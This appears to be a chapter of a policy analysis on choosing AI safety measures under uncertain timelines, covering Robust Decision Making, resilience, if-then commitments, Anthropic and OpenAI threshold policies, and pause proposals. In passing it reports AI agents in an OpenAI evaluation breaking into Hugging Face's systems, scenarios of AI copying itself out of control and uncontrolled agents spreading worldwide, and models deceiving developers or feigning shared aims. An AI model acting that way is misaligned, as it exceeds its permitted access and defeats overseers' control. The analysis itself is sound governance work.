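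That makes slow projects harder to justify without ruling them out. A planner who gave Kokotajlo's and Erdil's forecasts equal weight would put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at 35% or a little more, so it would still be more likely to come later or never. But a book begun today would not have its effect until around the end of 2031. If the chance of being too late is 50% rather than 20%, the book has to be twice as good as the quick alternative, before any allowance for neglect. A project with ten times the impact is still clearly worth doing, but a book only 50% better than the author's next option no longer is.

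## Choosing measures that hold up on every path

Whether a slow project is worth starting depends on the chance that AI arrives before it is finished, and forecasters such as Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree widely about that chance. A single funder can average their forecasts, but a government or coalition needs people on both sides to support the same plan. Researchers who study deep uncertainty suggest starting with the plans and leaving the forecast until later. They ask how badly each plan would do if the other side turned out to be right.

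### How Robust Decision Making works

The most relevant method here is Robust Decision Making (RDM), from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual approach, in which analysts settle on a best estimate of the future and recommend the best plan for it. That works if the estimate is accurate and nobody disputes it. Otherwise people argue about the projections instead of the solutions, or they agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

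RDM runs the analysis backwards:

1. The people involved agree on their goals, their candidate plans and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts run each plan through a computer model hundreds or thousands of times, with different assumptions each time.
3. They search the results for the conditions that separate the futures where a plan fails from those where it succeeds.
4. The group amends the plan to cope with those conditions, or decides that the fix isn't worth the trouble, and tests it again.

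The model doesn't have to predict anything. It only has to show what would follow from each set of assumptions.

RAND used the method in 2007 to help the Inland Empire Utilities Agency, a water wholesaler in a fast-growing part of Southern California. The agency's 2005 plan relied on using much more groundwater and recycled water, and did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures. In about 120 of them, the total cost, including the cost of shortages, was at least 20% above the agency's best estimate.

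The analysts varied six uncertain factors, but costs were high when three conditions occurred together: at least 10% less rain and snow, at least a 3% drop in the water seeping into the region's aquifers, and larger effects of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The plan did not fail when only two of these occurred. The agency could cut the failures to about 30 just by checking the gap between supply and demand every five years and acting if it grew too large. It also decided to expand recycling and store more surplus water for dry years, which reduced the failures to 25. A longer list of improvements would have removed nearly all the failures but would have been harder to carry out.

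These results come from a model, so they don't show that the region will be better supplied in 2030. But RAND reports that the agency won support for the new plan even from customers who doubted climate change, which is the kind of agreement AI planners need.

### An invented example

Suppose a funder has to choose among three plans for AI safety. The invented scores below show how much good each plan would do if AI arrived early, at a middle date or late. The numbers in brackets are regrets, meaning how far each plan falls short of the best plan for that future.

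| Plan | Early | Middling | Late | Largest regret | Expected value at 70/20/10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early-only | 10 (0) | 4 (2) | 2 (10) | 10 | 8.0 |
| Late-only | 1 (9) | 6 (0) | 12 (0) | 9 | 3.1 |
| Mix | 7 (3) | 6 (0) | 7 (5) | 5 | 6.8 |

The mix is never more than 5 points short of the best plan, so a funder who wants to keep the largest regret small would choose it. A funder who gives early arrival a 70% chance and wants the highest expected value would choose the early-only plan, which scores 8.0 against 6.8.

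This second funder might have a partner who expects AI to come late, with probabilities of 20%, 20% and 60%. By the partner's estimate, the late-only plan is worth 8.6, the mix 6.8 and the early-only plan 4.0. If either imposes their favourite plan, the other loses more than 4.5 points by their own estimate. If they settle on the mix, the funder loses 1.2 and the partner 1.8. For people who have to work together, these smaller losses seem a better reason to choose the mix than a general dislike of regret.

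RDM can also identify the beliefs that would justify rejecting the mix. If the chance of a middling date stays at 20%, the early-only plan has the highest expected value when early arrival is more than 55% likely, the late-only plan does when it is less than about 36% likely, and the mix does in between. So the partners only have to agree on which of these three ranges the probability of early arrival falls in, not on an exact number.

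### Do probabilities come in anyway?

A sceptic could say that the regret table still relies on hidden probability judgements, made when choosing which futures to include. If the "late" column is removed, the early-only plan's largest regret falls to 2, against 3 for the mix, so the early-only plan becomes the preferred choice. The method treats any omitted future as impossible and allows any included one to determine the result, however unlikely it is.

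The result also depends on which plans are compared. A fourth plan might do no good unless AI comes late, when it scores 20. Its largest regret is 10, so someone minimizing their largest regret wouldn't pick it. But including it raises the best available score if AI comes late, which increases the mix's largest regret to 13. They would now pick the late-only plan, whose largest regret is still 9.

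The sceptic is right about this, and it is a concern for anyone who mechanically chooses the plan with the smallest maximum regret. Analysts using RDM don't have to apply the rule that way. Calling a future plausible is a weaker claim than giving it a probability, and analysts can test a plan against many sets of probabilities to show where the choice changes, as with the 36% and 55% above.

Ordinary forecasts also depend on hidden assumptions. In 2007, when the US Congress was debating whether to renew federal terrorism insurance, two government agencies estimated that the insurance would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after a large attack, which many people thought unrealistic. Lempert and colleagues describe how RAND varied that compensation from none to full, along with 16 other factors, and found that the insurance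 saved taxpayers money over most of the range.

### What people have tried with AI

In *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration* (2025), Lempert argues that advice based on predictions often undermines trust when the future is deeply uncertain. Lempert would rather have experts use several models, keep learning, and work out robust solutions with decision-makers and the public. The paper is about the surge in human activity since around 1950 and its effects on the planet, but its point about trust resembles Ord's worry about a predicted year for AGI passing without AGI arriving.

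Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, applies RDM's reasoning to AI companies. Their safety policies mostly try to prevent disasters, and each company decides what would trigger its response. Mengesha worries about cases that no single policy covers, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control but fails to improve itself. A public authority could keep a library of such scenarios. AI companies, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file what they would do, and the authority would look for gaps and conflicts. They could share these plans even if they disagreed about how likely a disaster is. Mengesha only designs this registry and doesn't model how well any of the responses would work.

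In each of RAND's "Day After AGI" exercises, ten to sixteen people spend two hours working through a simulated crisis that usually gets worse halfway through. In many runs they play senior US officials advising the president. In autumn 2025, RAND's Rich Girven said the exercises had been run 52 times across nine scenarios over the previous year, and RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* now puts the total in the hundreds.

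One scenario begins with a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure that kills 26 people in Los Angeles. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario*, describe four runs of it. The players didn't know who was responsible, and the right response depended on the answer. If it was China, they wanted to get ready for aggression elsewhere, for example around Taiwan. If it was an AI that nobody controlled, they needed China's help to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, so they looked for steps worth taking whoever was to blame:

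- stronger cyberdefences for critical infrastructure and military communications
- isolating data centres that the attackers might have compromised
- plans for disabling dangerous robots, drones and vehicles

This applies RDM's way of thinking to a handful of possible culprits through discussion. Other scenarios produced different priorities. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about a pandemic started by the accidental release of an AI-generated virus. Better biological surveillance and early warning came out as the most important capability to build.

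The exercises have a major limitation for planning across timelines, because the Robot Insurgency crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future and players assume that technology and politics are otherwise much as they are today. A measure that does well in this crisis may work regardless of who launched the attack, but nobody has tested it against AI arriving in 2035. Smith and colleagues also left comparing scenarios for later work, so their list of robust steps comes from a single crisis.

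Nobody appears to have built an AI equivalent of the water model. Such a model would test a safety plan against thousands of combinations of arrival date, takeoff speed, leading country and type of technology, and show where the plan fails. RAND's *Expert Insights* lists water, energy and coastal resilience as areas where RAND uses RDM.

Part of the difficulty is that water planners know roughly how rainfall turns into supply, while nobody has a good model of how much, say, an extra year of research on monitoring lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe. Forecasters do have models that estimate the dates of AI milestones from computing power and research effort, but those don't measure the effect of safety work. Running thousands of simulations based on guesses wouldn't make the guesses more reliable, but it could still be useful for showing which ones affect the choice of plan.

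### Resilience as a policy for both camps

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue for robust policies without relying on simulation. In the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they forecast that AI's effects will arrive gradually, because organisations are slow to adopt new technology and will keep people in charge of important decisions. But they don't expect everyone to accept this forecast, and they want policies that people who expect superintelligence could also support.

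Narayanan and Kapoor don't think probabilities can settle which policies to choose. Insurers can price car accidents because there have been many, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules. AI catastrophe has no similar record and no precise model, so estimates of its probability can differ by orders of magnitude. Governments can't simply compromise between the two sides either, because some measures that reduce the risks one side worries about increase the risks that worry the other. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and leave everyone exposed to flaws in the same few models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore prefer policies that will help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong.

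This leads them to resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong. They expect three groups of measures to help whatever AI turns out to be like:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press
- building knowledge and capacity, through research on AI risks, technical expertise in government and transparency from developers
- specific defences, such as early warning systems, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers

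A fourth group of measures includes promoting competition, partly through openly released models, and dividing oversight among several regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor cautiously recommend these steps, though they admit that the steps might make a superintelligence harder to control. They want governments to be ready to change course.

That recommendation fails their own test. They reject restrictions on who can have powerful AI partly because these would do harm if AI is normal, but open release could do harm if it isn't. Being ready to change course helps only with steps a government can reverse, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Someone who applied the principle evenly would be wary of both policies and spend first on the other three groups.

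Narayanan and Kapoor returned to the argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. Thompson agrees with them that AI is affecting jobs slowly, but thinks its dangers could justify stopping companies from releasing some products. They call an intervention more "extraordinary" the more it acts on harms that haven't happened, restricts people who didn't cause them, and bypasses normal lawmaking. Nuclear controls were enormously costly, but they could at least rely on enriched uranium being hard to obtain, and AI has no such bottleneck. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that because openly available models are only months behind the best, restrictions gain a few months at most, and governments would have to keep tightening them.

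But a few months matter little if AI takes decades to transform society, while in a takeoff that lasts a year they could be a large share of the time defenders have to prepare. Schools, hospitals and power grids are poorly defended. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that restricting access might help in the short run, and that the transition won't be smooth by default.

They also say that governments underinvest in resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few companies. At the time of writing, they had yet to see concrete federal action even where both camps agree, such as on transparency and auditing. A measure that looks good in every future can still fail because nobody carries it out.

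People with very different forecasts recommend similar measures. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, an essay on LessWrong, rejects the forecast that AI will be a normal technology but allows that the policy conclusions drawn from it may be right, because defences have to keep pace with attackers if AI is advancing so unusually. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock think AI could cause a transition as large as the Industrial Revolution, and want governments to build the capacity to regulate it before deciding what the rules should be. They propose reporting requirements, whistleblower protection, testing before release and better security, paid for mostly by taxpayers.

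Winter and Bullock still need a rough probability. They first assume a "real possibility" of transformative AI within about ten years, and someone who thought the chance was negligible wouldn't pay for the preparations. But this assumption is much weaker than predicting a date, and both Kokotajlo and Erdil could accept it.

### How much common measures depend on the path

The value of biodefence probably depends least on how AI develops. Natural pandemics would justify much of it even if AI progress stopped. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest better screening of orders for synthetic biology, tracking access to dangerous materials, and asking trusted experts to look for gaps by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. These defences apply when an attacker needs materials and equipment, so they don't rely on knowing which company or country built the AI. They don't address most other dangers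 from AI.

Incident reporting is cheap and useful on almost any path, as long as companies actually report. The EU's AI Act requires it, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* warns that the duty has important limits, and cites incidents from May and June 2026 to illustrate the risk that companies will underreport. Reports are more valuable if AI progress is slow, because governments then have time to learn from one incident before the next. Mengesha thinks that less time to respond and more severe harms could make such learning impossible.

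Security for model weights matters more if progress is fast. If progress is slow and open models catch up, a stolen model loses much of its advantage within months. In a fast takeoff, a thief could gain a system that speeds up AI research just when a small lead matters most. Since the strongest security takes years to build, a company has to start before it knows how fast progress will be, and accept that it may spend more than it needed to.

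Outside testing gives governments better information on any path, provided the tests measure the right things. But the details of a testing requirement can tie it to one kind of technology. In June 2026, Amodei called for mandatory third-party tests of models above a certain computing threshold, Public TV reported. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. Such a threshold could miss dangerous models if developers learn to train them with much less computing power. Winter and Bullock would let regulators update such definitions without a new statute.

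Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases. The value of blocking them depends on the path much more than the value of testing does, and the same is true of other limits on development. Strict limits could be worth more than everything else in the plan if a dangerous superintelligence is close, but if AI is a normal technology, they delay its benefits and strengthen the largest companies for little gain. Robustness can't settle this choice, because every option has a large regret in some future. It is still a reason to prepare to impose limits, by training inspectors and giving regulators the information they would need, since little is lost if the limits never prove necessary.

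### When there is no time to recover

Resilience works best when people have time to notice a problem and repair the damage. In the second half of the Robot Insurgency scenario, set one week after the attack, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had spread through computer systems worldwide and taken over factories. Many players thought an effective response might be nearly impossible by then. They wanted backup systems, secure communications and a detailed plan, which somebody would have had to prepare before the crisis.

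In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) expects resilience to become more valuable as AI accidents become more severe and spread more easily. A country that comes second in the race to advanced AI could overtake the winner by losing less to accidents. This is a good reason to invest in resilience for bad futures as well as mild ones. But Jackson's four scenarios all lie between radical abundance and cataclysm, so the country survives in each of them and can still recover.

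Narayanan and Kapoor also address the fastest path. They expect organisations to trust AI with important decisions only after it has proved reliable in less important ones, and they think AI will also help to detect deceptive models. Their argument is weakest where it assumes slow adoption. A hospital may take years to adopt a new model, but an AI company can use one in its own research as soon as training ends. Based on METR's estimate, AI already seems to be speeding up Anthropic's research. If a takeoff happened mainly inside one company, slow adoption elsewhere would do little to delay it.

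Adding a very fast takeoff to the invented table as a fourth future can change which plan has the smallest maximum regret. If the early-only plan scores 20 in that future, the mix 8 and the late-only plan 0, the mix's largest regret rises from 5 to 12, while the early-only plan's stays at 10. Anyone who takes that future seriously will want the mix to include more of what would help in it, such as Hobbhahn's monitoring and control, even though those measures would not seem worth the resources in most of the other futures.

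## Committing now to act when thresholds are crossed

Someone who doubts there will be a fast takeoff won't want to spend much on Hobbhahn's monitoring and control today, but might agree to pay for them once AI shows a particular dangerous ability. An if-then commitment is a promise of this kind, in which a developer agrees to have safeguard Y in place if its model can do X, and to delay the model if Y isn't ready. Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea in 2023, explains it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024).

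People who disagree about when AI will gain a given capability can make the same promise to act if it does. Those who expect the capability next year think the promise will soon bring important safeguards, while those who expect it in 2050, or never, think it will require little of them beyond some regular testing.

These commitments still require some forecasting, because a developer has to start on the slowest safeguards years before the AI capability they guard against appears. Karnofsky suggests that companies use their own forecasts to plan this work. People with different forecasts may then disagree about when to start, even if they agree about what to build.

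### A promise about biological weapons

Karnofsky works through an example, in which the danger is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. The commitment has four parts:

- The capability: the model could guide a malicious person through making and releasing a catastrophic weapon, with a substantial chance of success. Karnofsky imagines someone with a college education, about $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. "Substantial" might mean more than 10%.
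- The test: ideally, researchers would give some people like this the model and others only ordinary resources, then see who succeeded. Nobody can run that experiment safely. Volunteers could attempt the hardest steps with a harmless microbe instead, but this is slow and expensive, so developers mostly ask models questions about biology and chemistry.
- The safeguard: even a determined user must reliably fail to get this help from the model, and terrorists must be very unlikely to obtain its weights.
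- What follows if the safeguard isn't ready: the developer must not release the model, or even store it. In practice, this probably means pausing development when tests show that the ability is close.

Answering the test questions is easier than building a weapon, so a model that does badly on them is probably safe, but one that does well isn't necessarily dangerous. Karnofsky therefore suggests leaving a buffer by applying the safeguards when test results suggest that a model is getting close to the threshold. A separate team checks the safeguards by trying to break them.

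He warned that all this was experimental, and that nobody should assume the commitments would be good enough to contain extremely dangerous abilities if they arrived within a few years. He also expected voluntary promises to fail in the long run without regulation, because companies would race towards large commercial opportunities.

### Signposts, triggers and the Thames

Planners in other fields have used similar methods for decades. In the early 1990s, James Dewar and colleagues at RAND developed assumption-based planning for the US Army. Planners list the assumptions their plan depends on and identify the ones that could fail. For each of these, they choose a signpost, an observable quantity they can monitor for early signs of failure. They also try to make the failure less likely, and prepare for it in case it happens anyway.

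Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues extended this approach in 2013 with dynamic adaptive policy pathways. Planners work out the conditions under which each measure would no longer be enough. A flood wall might be enough for half a metre of sea-level rise, whether that takes 40 years or 100. The planners then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, of the measures they could switch to at that point and the choices that would close off others. A trigger is the signpost reading at which they have to start preparing to switch.

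London's flood defences are a well-known example. When the Environment Agency adopted its Thames Estuary 2100 plan in 2012, it didn't know how fast the sea would rise. It decided to maintain and raise the existing defences first. Later it could upgrade the Thames Barrier, which closes to keep out very high tides, or build a new barrier further downstream. It could postpone this choice as long as it kept the necessary land available. The agency monitors ten indicators, including the sea level and the condition of the defences. After a review in 2023, it brought forward the deadline for raising the defences in inner London by 15 years, to 2050. It also plans to decide by 2040 how to upgrade or replace the barrier, and to have the upgraded or new barrier working by 2070.

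Because 30 years pass between that choice and its completion, the trigger has to be set at a lower sea level if the sea is rising faster. Suppose the present defences can cope with another 100 cm of sea-level rise. At 1 cm a year, the agency has to decide by the time the sea has risen 70 cm. At 2 cm a year, it has to decide by 40 cm.

The same calculation for AI gives very early triggers. Suppose a dangerous ability appears when models reach a time horizon of 40 hours, and the safeguard takes a year to build. If horizons double every four months, they double three times in that year, so the developer has to start building it when the horizon is only five hours.

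Anthropic's first policy included a buffer like this, which left room for models to grow sixfold in scale between passing a test and reaching the threshold. Anthropic dropped the requirement in October 2024 because it couldn't confidently predict how large the buffer should be. The right size is indeed hard to predict, but that uncertainty is also a reason for a larger margin.

AI developers have a harder job than the Environment Agency in two other ways. They have no instrument as reliable as a tide gauge, and their tests may not detect an ability in time. They could also lose business to competitors by acting too early, a risk London doesn't face in building its barrier.

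### Anthropic's promises

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy sets out AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

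The biological weapons threshold was the first to matter. In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards when it released Claude Opus 4. These include stronger security for the model's weights, and smaller models called classifiers that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic hadn't established that Claude Opus 4 could give serious help with weapons, but it activated the safeguards because it could no longer rule this out. Karnofsky had recommended acting on this kind of doubt.

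The safeguards had some weaknesses. Eight days before activating them, Anthropic had changed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that a biological catastrophe would be more likely to come from many users bypassing the safeguards than from an employee stealing the weights. Anthropic also disclosed an eleven-month gap in the classifiers that it hadn't noticed earlier, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report of the same name.

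The thresholds for automated research have changed more. In 2025, one of them was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level AI researcher. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic said that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross this threshold, but that this was getting harder to be sure of. Anthropic still published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, which was close to what it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold.

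Two weeks later, Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The current version has no threshold for entry-level research. Its threshold for automated research is crossed if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a large part of the reason. If a normal year brought a ninefold gain in effective scale, a year at double the pace would bring an 81-fold gain.

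The rewrite also changed what Anthropic must do when it crosses a threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone. For automated research, its own plans include logging all critical development work, using AI to search the logs for threats, and ambitious security research. Under the much stricter industry recommendations, every leading developer should be able to protect its weights from well-resourced attackers, stop even its own chief executive from misusing the models, and make a strong argument that the models don't have dangerous goals.

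Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead in building a model past the automated research threshold, or if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures that it has not yet matched. Neither promise covers a close race against competitors with weak safety measures, which is the situation that worries many people most. In other cases like this, the company says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing.

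Anthropic met the automated research threshold within months. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the company had already crossed the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reported that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still working out the implications.

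One of the planned safeguards was ready by then. In February, Anthropic had set a goal of finding ways around its biological and chemical classifiers at least as well as all participants in its public bug bounty combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company met this goal in October, ahead of a January 2027 deadline.

### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework*, from 2023, allowed the company to release a model only if its risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards, and required it to stop developing a model whose risk remained "critical". In April 2025 OpenAI revised the framework, replacing these rules with two capability levels, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

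Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had dropped its rule against releasing anything above medium risk, and might release a critical-risk model if a competitor had already released a similar one. Dropping the medium rule matters less than it seems to, because the old scores already accounted for safeguards. The exception for competitors weakens the framework more. OpenAI also moved persuasion, such as political manipulation, out of the framework and into its ordinary usage rules.

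OpenAI's first test also involved biology. In June 2025 it warned that its models were approaching its High threshold, and in July it applied the High safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definite proof that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Within about ten months of Karnofsky's essay, both companies had acted on thresholds much like his example.

A harder test came in the summer of 2026, when AI agents running one of OpenAI's cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI says in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned training run for longer.

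OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, announced that the company couldn't rule out that Astra, a new model it was testing, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. A model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal. OpenAI paused work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, and monitored the model whenever it used tools. The monitoring increased the computing needed for the work it covered by roughly 20%.

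On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical but judged its safeguards good enough for release. It had restarted the large training run four days earlier. In tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks, compared with 59% for an earlier model. OpenAI added further safeguards for the attempts that get through, but it alone decided that these were enough.

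OpenAI's pause is the best evidence that a company will accept real delays for safety. It is weaker evidence for if-then commitments, because the two-week halt followed an accident and the threshold led only to further restrictions. OpenAI also seems to have worked out much of its response as it went along. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic complained after the 2025 rewrite that the company still hadn't decided how to respond to Critical capabilities. It is also unclear who will handle the next case. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded the responsible team in July, which OpenAI denies (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*).

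| Company | Threshold | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Help with known chemical or biological weapons | Anthropic activated safeguards in May 2025 |
| Anthropic | Copying itself and surviving without human help | Anthropic reduced it to a prompt for more tests in 2024; it is not among the current thresholds |
| Anthropic | Automating entry-level AI research | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |
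| Anthropic | Doubling the pace of AI progress | Anthropic revised the definition in April and July 2026, and declared the threshold met in November |
| OpenAI | High, biology | OpenAI applied safeguards from July 2025 |
| OpenAI | High, cybersecurity | OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026 |
| OpenAI | Critical, cybersecurity | OpenAI declared it met in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Persuasion | OpenAI moved it out of the framework in 2025 |

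### What the law adds

Some of these promises now have legal force. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act has required the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to define unacceptable levels of risk in advance and not to go ahead with a model that exceeds them.

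These laws mostly let companies choose their own thresholds and tests. That may be sensible while the science is young, but a company that can be fined for breaking its framework has a reason to promise less in it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework to explain how it meets the Californian and European rules, while its Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further than the law requires. Anthropic also uses separate documents for legal compliance. Regulators therefore may not be able to enforce the companies' best-known promises.

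### Promises that change when they bind

One objection is that a company can rewrite its promise just as the promise becomes hard to keep. The timing of several changes at Anthropic supports this. The company narrowed its security standard eight days before it had to meet that standard. It dropped the entry-level research threshold two weeks after admitting that it could hardly rule out that a model had reached it. In July 2026 it changed the definition of a doubling in AI progress, a week before the date at which its next Risk Report assessed its models.

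*Retroactive If-Then Commitments* argues more broadly that if people had written commitments in 2020, they might have promised to pause when AI showed signs of deceiving its developers or pretending to share their aims. Models have since done this or come close, and development has continued. People may get used to each ability as it arrives and decide that the dangerous one must be further off.

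Karnofsky replies that early commitments, which he called prototypes in 2024, were always going to need revision. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) argues that companies should adopt imperfect measures early and improve them, much as they do with products. Waiting for mature science could mean having no safeguards when they are needed. The Environment Agency also revised its plan, and that isn't generally seen as breaking a promise.

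But the agency changed its dates because it had learned more about the sea, and the change made its plan stricter. Some of Anthropic's revisions also reflect better understanding. The July change clarified that the threshold isn't met if AI is only offsetting a slowdown from other causes, which fits the threshold's purpose of detecting runaway acceleration. Anthropic declared the threshold met four months later anyway, so the change did little to release it from its commitments.

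The February rewrite is harder to defend in this way, because Anthropic hadn't learned that the dangers were smaller. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one company paused while less careful ones carried on, though it acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen". The argument may well be right, and Karnofsky had suggested in 2024 that commitments include an escape clause for this situation. But a clause that applied only once a less careful competitor was close to overtaking Anthropic would have kept the original promise in force until then.

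GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an assessment by an AI governance research institute, concludes that honesty about these limits is better than a promise that the company wouldn't keep. It also raises the concern that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. It welcomes the new Risk Reports, which at least give outsiders something to check. METR has already used one to disagree publicly with Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low.

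Stricter rules for changing thresholds would make it easier to tell whether a company is weakening one because it has learned something or because it is backing away from a commitment. A company could let a weaker threshold take effect only after it had dealt with any model already close to the old threshold. It could also ask an outside body to approve the change. At present, Anthropic's chief executive and the officer responsible for its safety policy propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting a trust that oversees the company's mission.

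Until companies adopt rules like these, planners should expect more from the thresholds and safeguards in these commitments than from the promise to stop. Anthropic built classifiers and OpenAI held back a major training run for weeks, but no leading company has yet stopped for a year because a safeguard wasn't ready. The strongest security for model weights could take several years to build.

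## Slowing development while the uncertainty lasts

If the strongest security takes several years to build and dangerous AI may arrive sooner, one response is to slow AI development until the safeguards are ready. Supporters make gaining time their first priority because research, hiring, laws and treaties all require it.

The case for slowing development doesn't depend on a confident forecast. Suppose making AI safe is equally likely to take 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 years, and dangerous AI is equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 years away. If the two are independent, safety work finishes first 40% of the time. A two-year delay raises that to 60%, and a four-year delay to 76%. These numbers are invented, and gains of this size require safety work to continue at its usual speed during the delay. If dangerous AI is 30 years away, safety work finishes first anyway and the delay gains nothing.

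### Pause first, then negotiate

The AI Futures Project would go further than any leading company. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The US would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. It would resume development only if the talks failed and China's leaders seemed determined to race regardless.

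Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary because making superintelligence safe will take many years, and the US lead is much shorter than that. AI companies hope to shorten the work by using AI to do safety research, but Lifland doubts that this will produce a solution people can be confident in within a year or two.

In "Plan A", the preferred deal and main story in *AI 2040*, the US and China agree to slow down and let each other check compliance, so superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Co-author Thomas Larsen told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development would take perhaps a decade "as opposed to just a single year". According to *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*, the deal is meant to hold because the most dangerous work is assumed to need large data centres and scarce chips, which are hard to hide. Neither side could therefore safely turn a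 big cluster into a sudden superintelligence project. Companies would also have to do their research openly, and others could catch up with the leaders. This addresses the danger that a few executives or officials end up as the only people with a superintelligence.

Life under Plan A would still change very quickly. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, the economy would roughly double every year, and only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s.

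"Plan B" is the fallback if there is no deal. The US develops AI as slowly as it can without losing to China, and looks for ways to slow China down so that the US can go slower too. "Plan S" is a longer stop that one supporter hopes would last more than 25 years. In the comments on its announcement of the scenario, the AI Futures Project said that Plan S might be better than Plan A.

A government could begin at home. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests four rules, and argues that the US could impose some form of pacing today with little preparation:

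- A temporary pause: companies must use all their computing power to serve customers, which leaves none for training.
- Fixed shares: at least 70% goes to outside customers and 25% to safety research, which companies must publish. A company that disguised ordinary research as safety work would be giving it to its competitors.
- A lag: only models that finished training at least nine months ago may help with AI research.
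- A risk limit: outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing an existential catastrophe, and the company must keep it below, for example, 1% a month.

The AI Futures Project admits that a 1% risk per month is enormous. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. The project originally thought a risk limit would be the best rule if competent assessors existed, but Lifland now prefers limits on the computing power that companies use for AI research.

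### Amodei's speed limit

Amodei (2026) agrees in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must slow down, but not that they should stop. He thinks the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of the time couldn't act coherently or deceive anyone, so studying their alignment would have been like doing psychology experiments on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, so an extra year or two before AI reaches critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used it well.

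Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since the summer, AI had begun to speed up AI research considerably. He was also worried by the agents that broke into Hugging Face, because he thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside each company with employee-like access, common limits among companies in democracies, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own.

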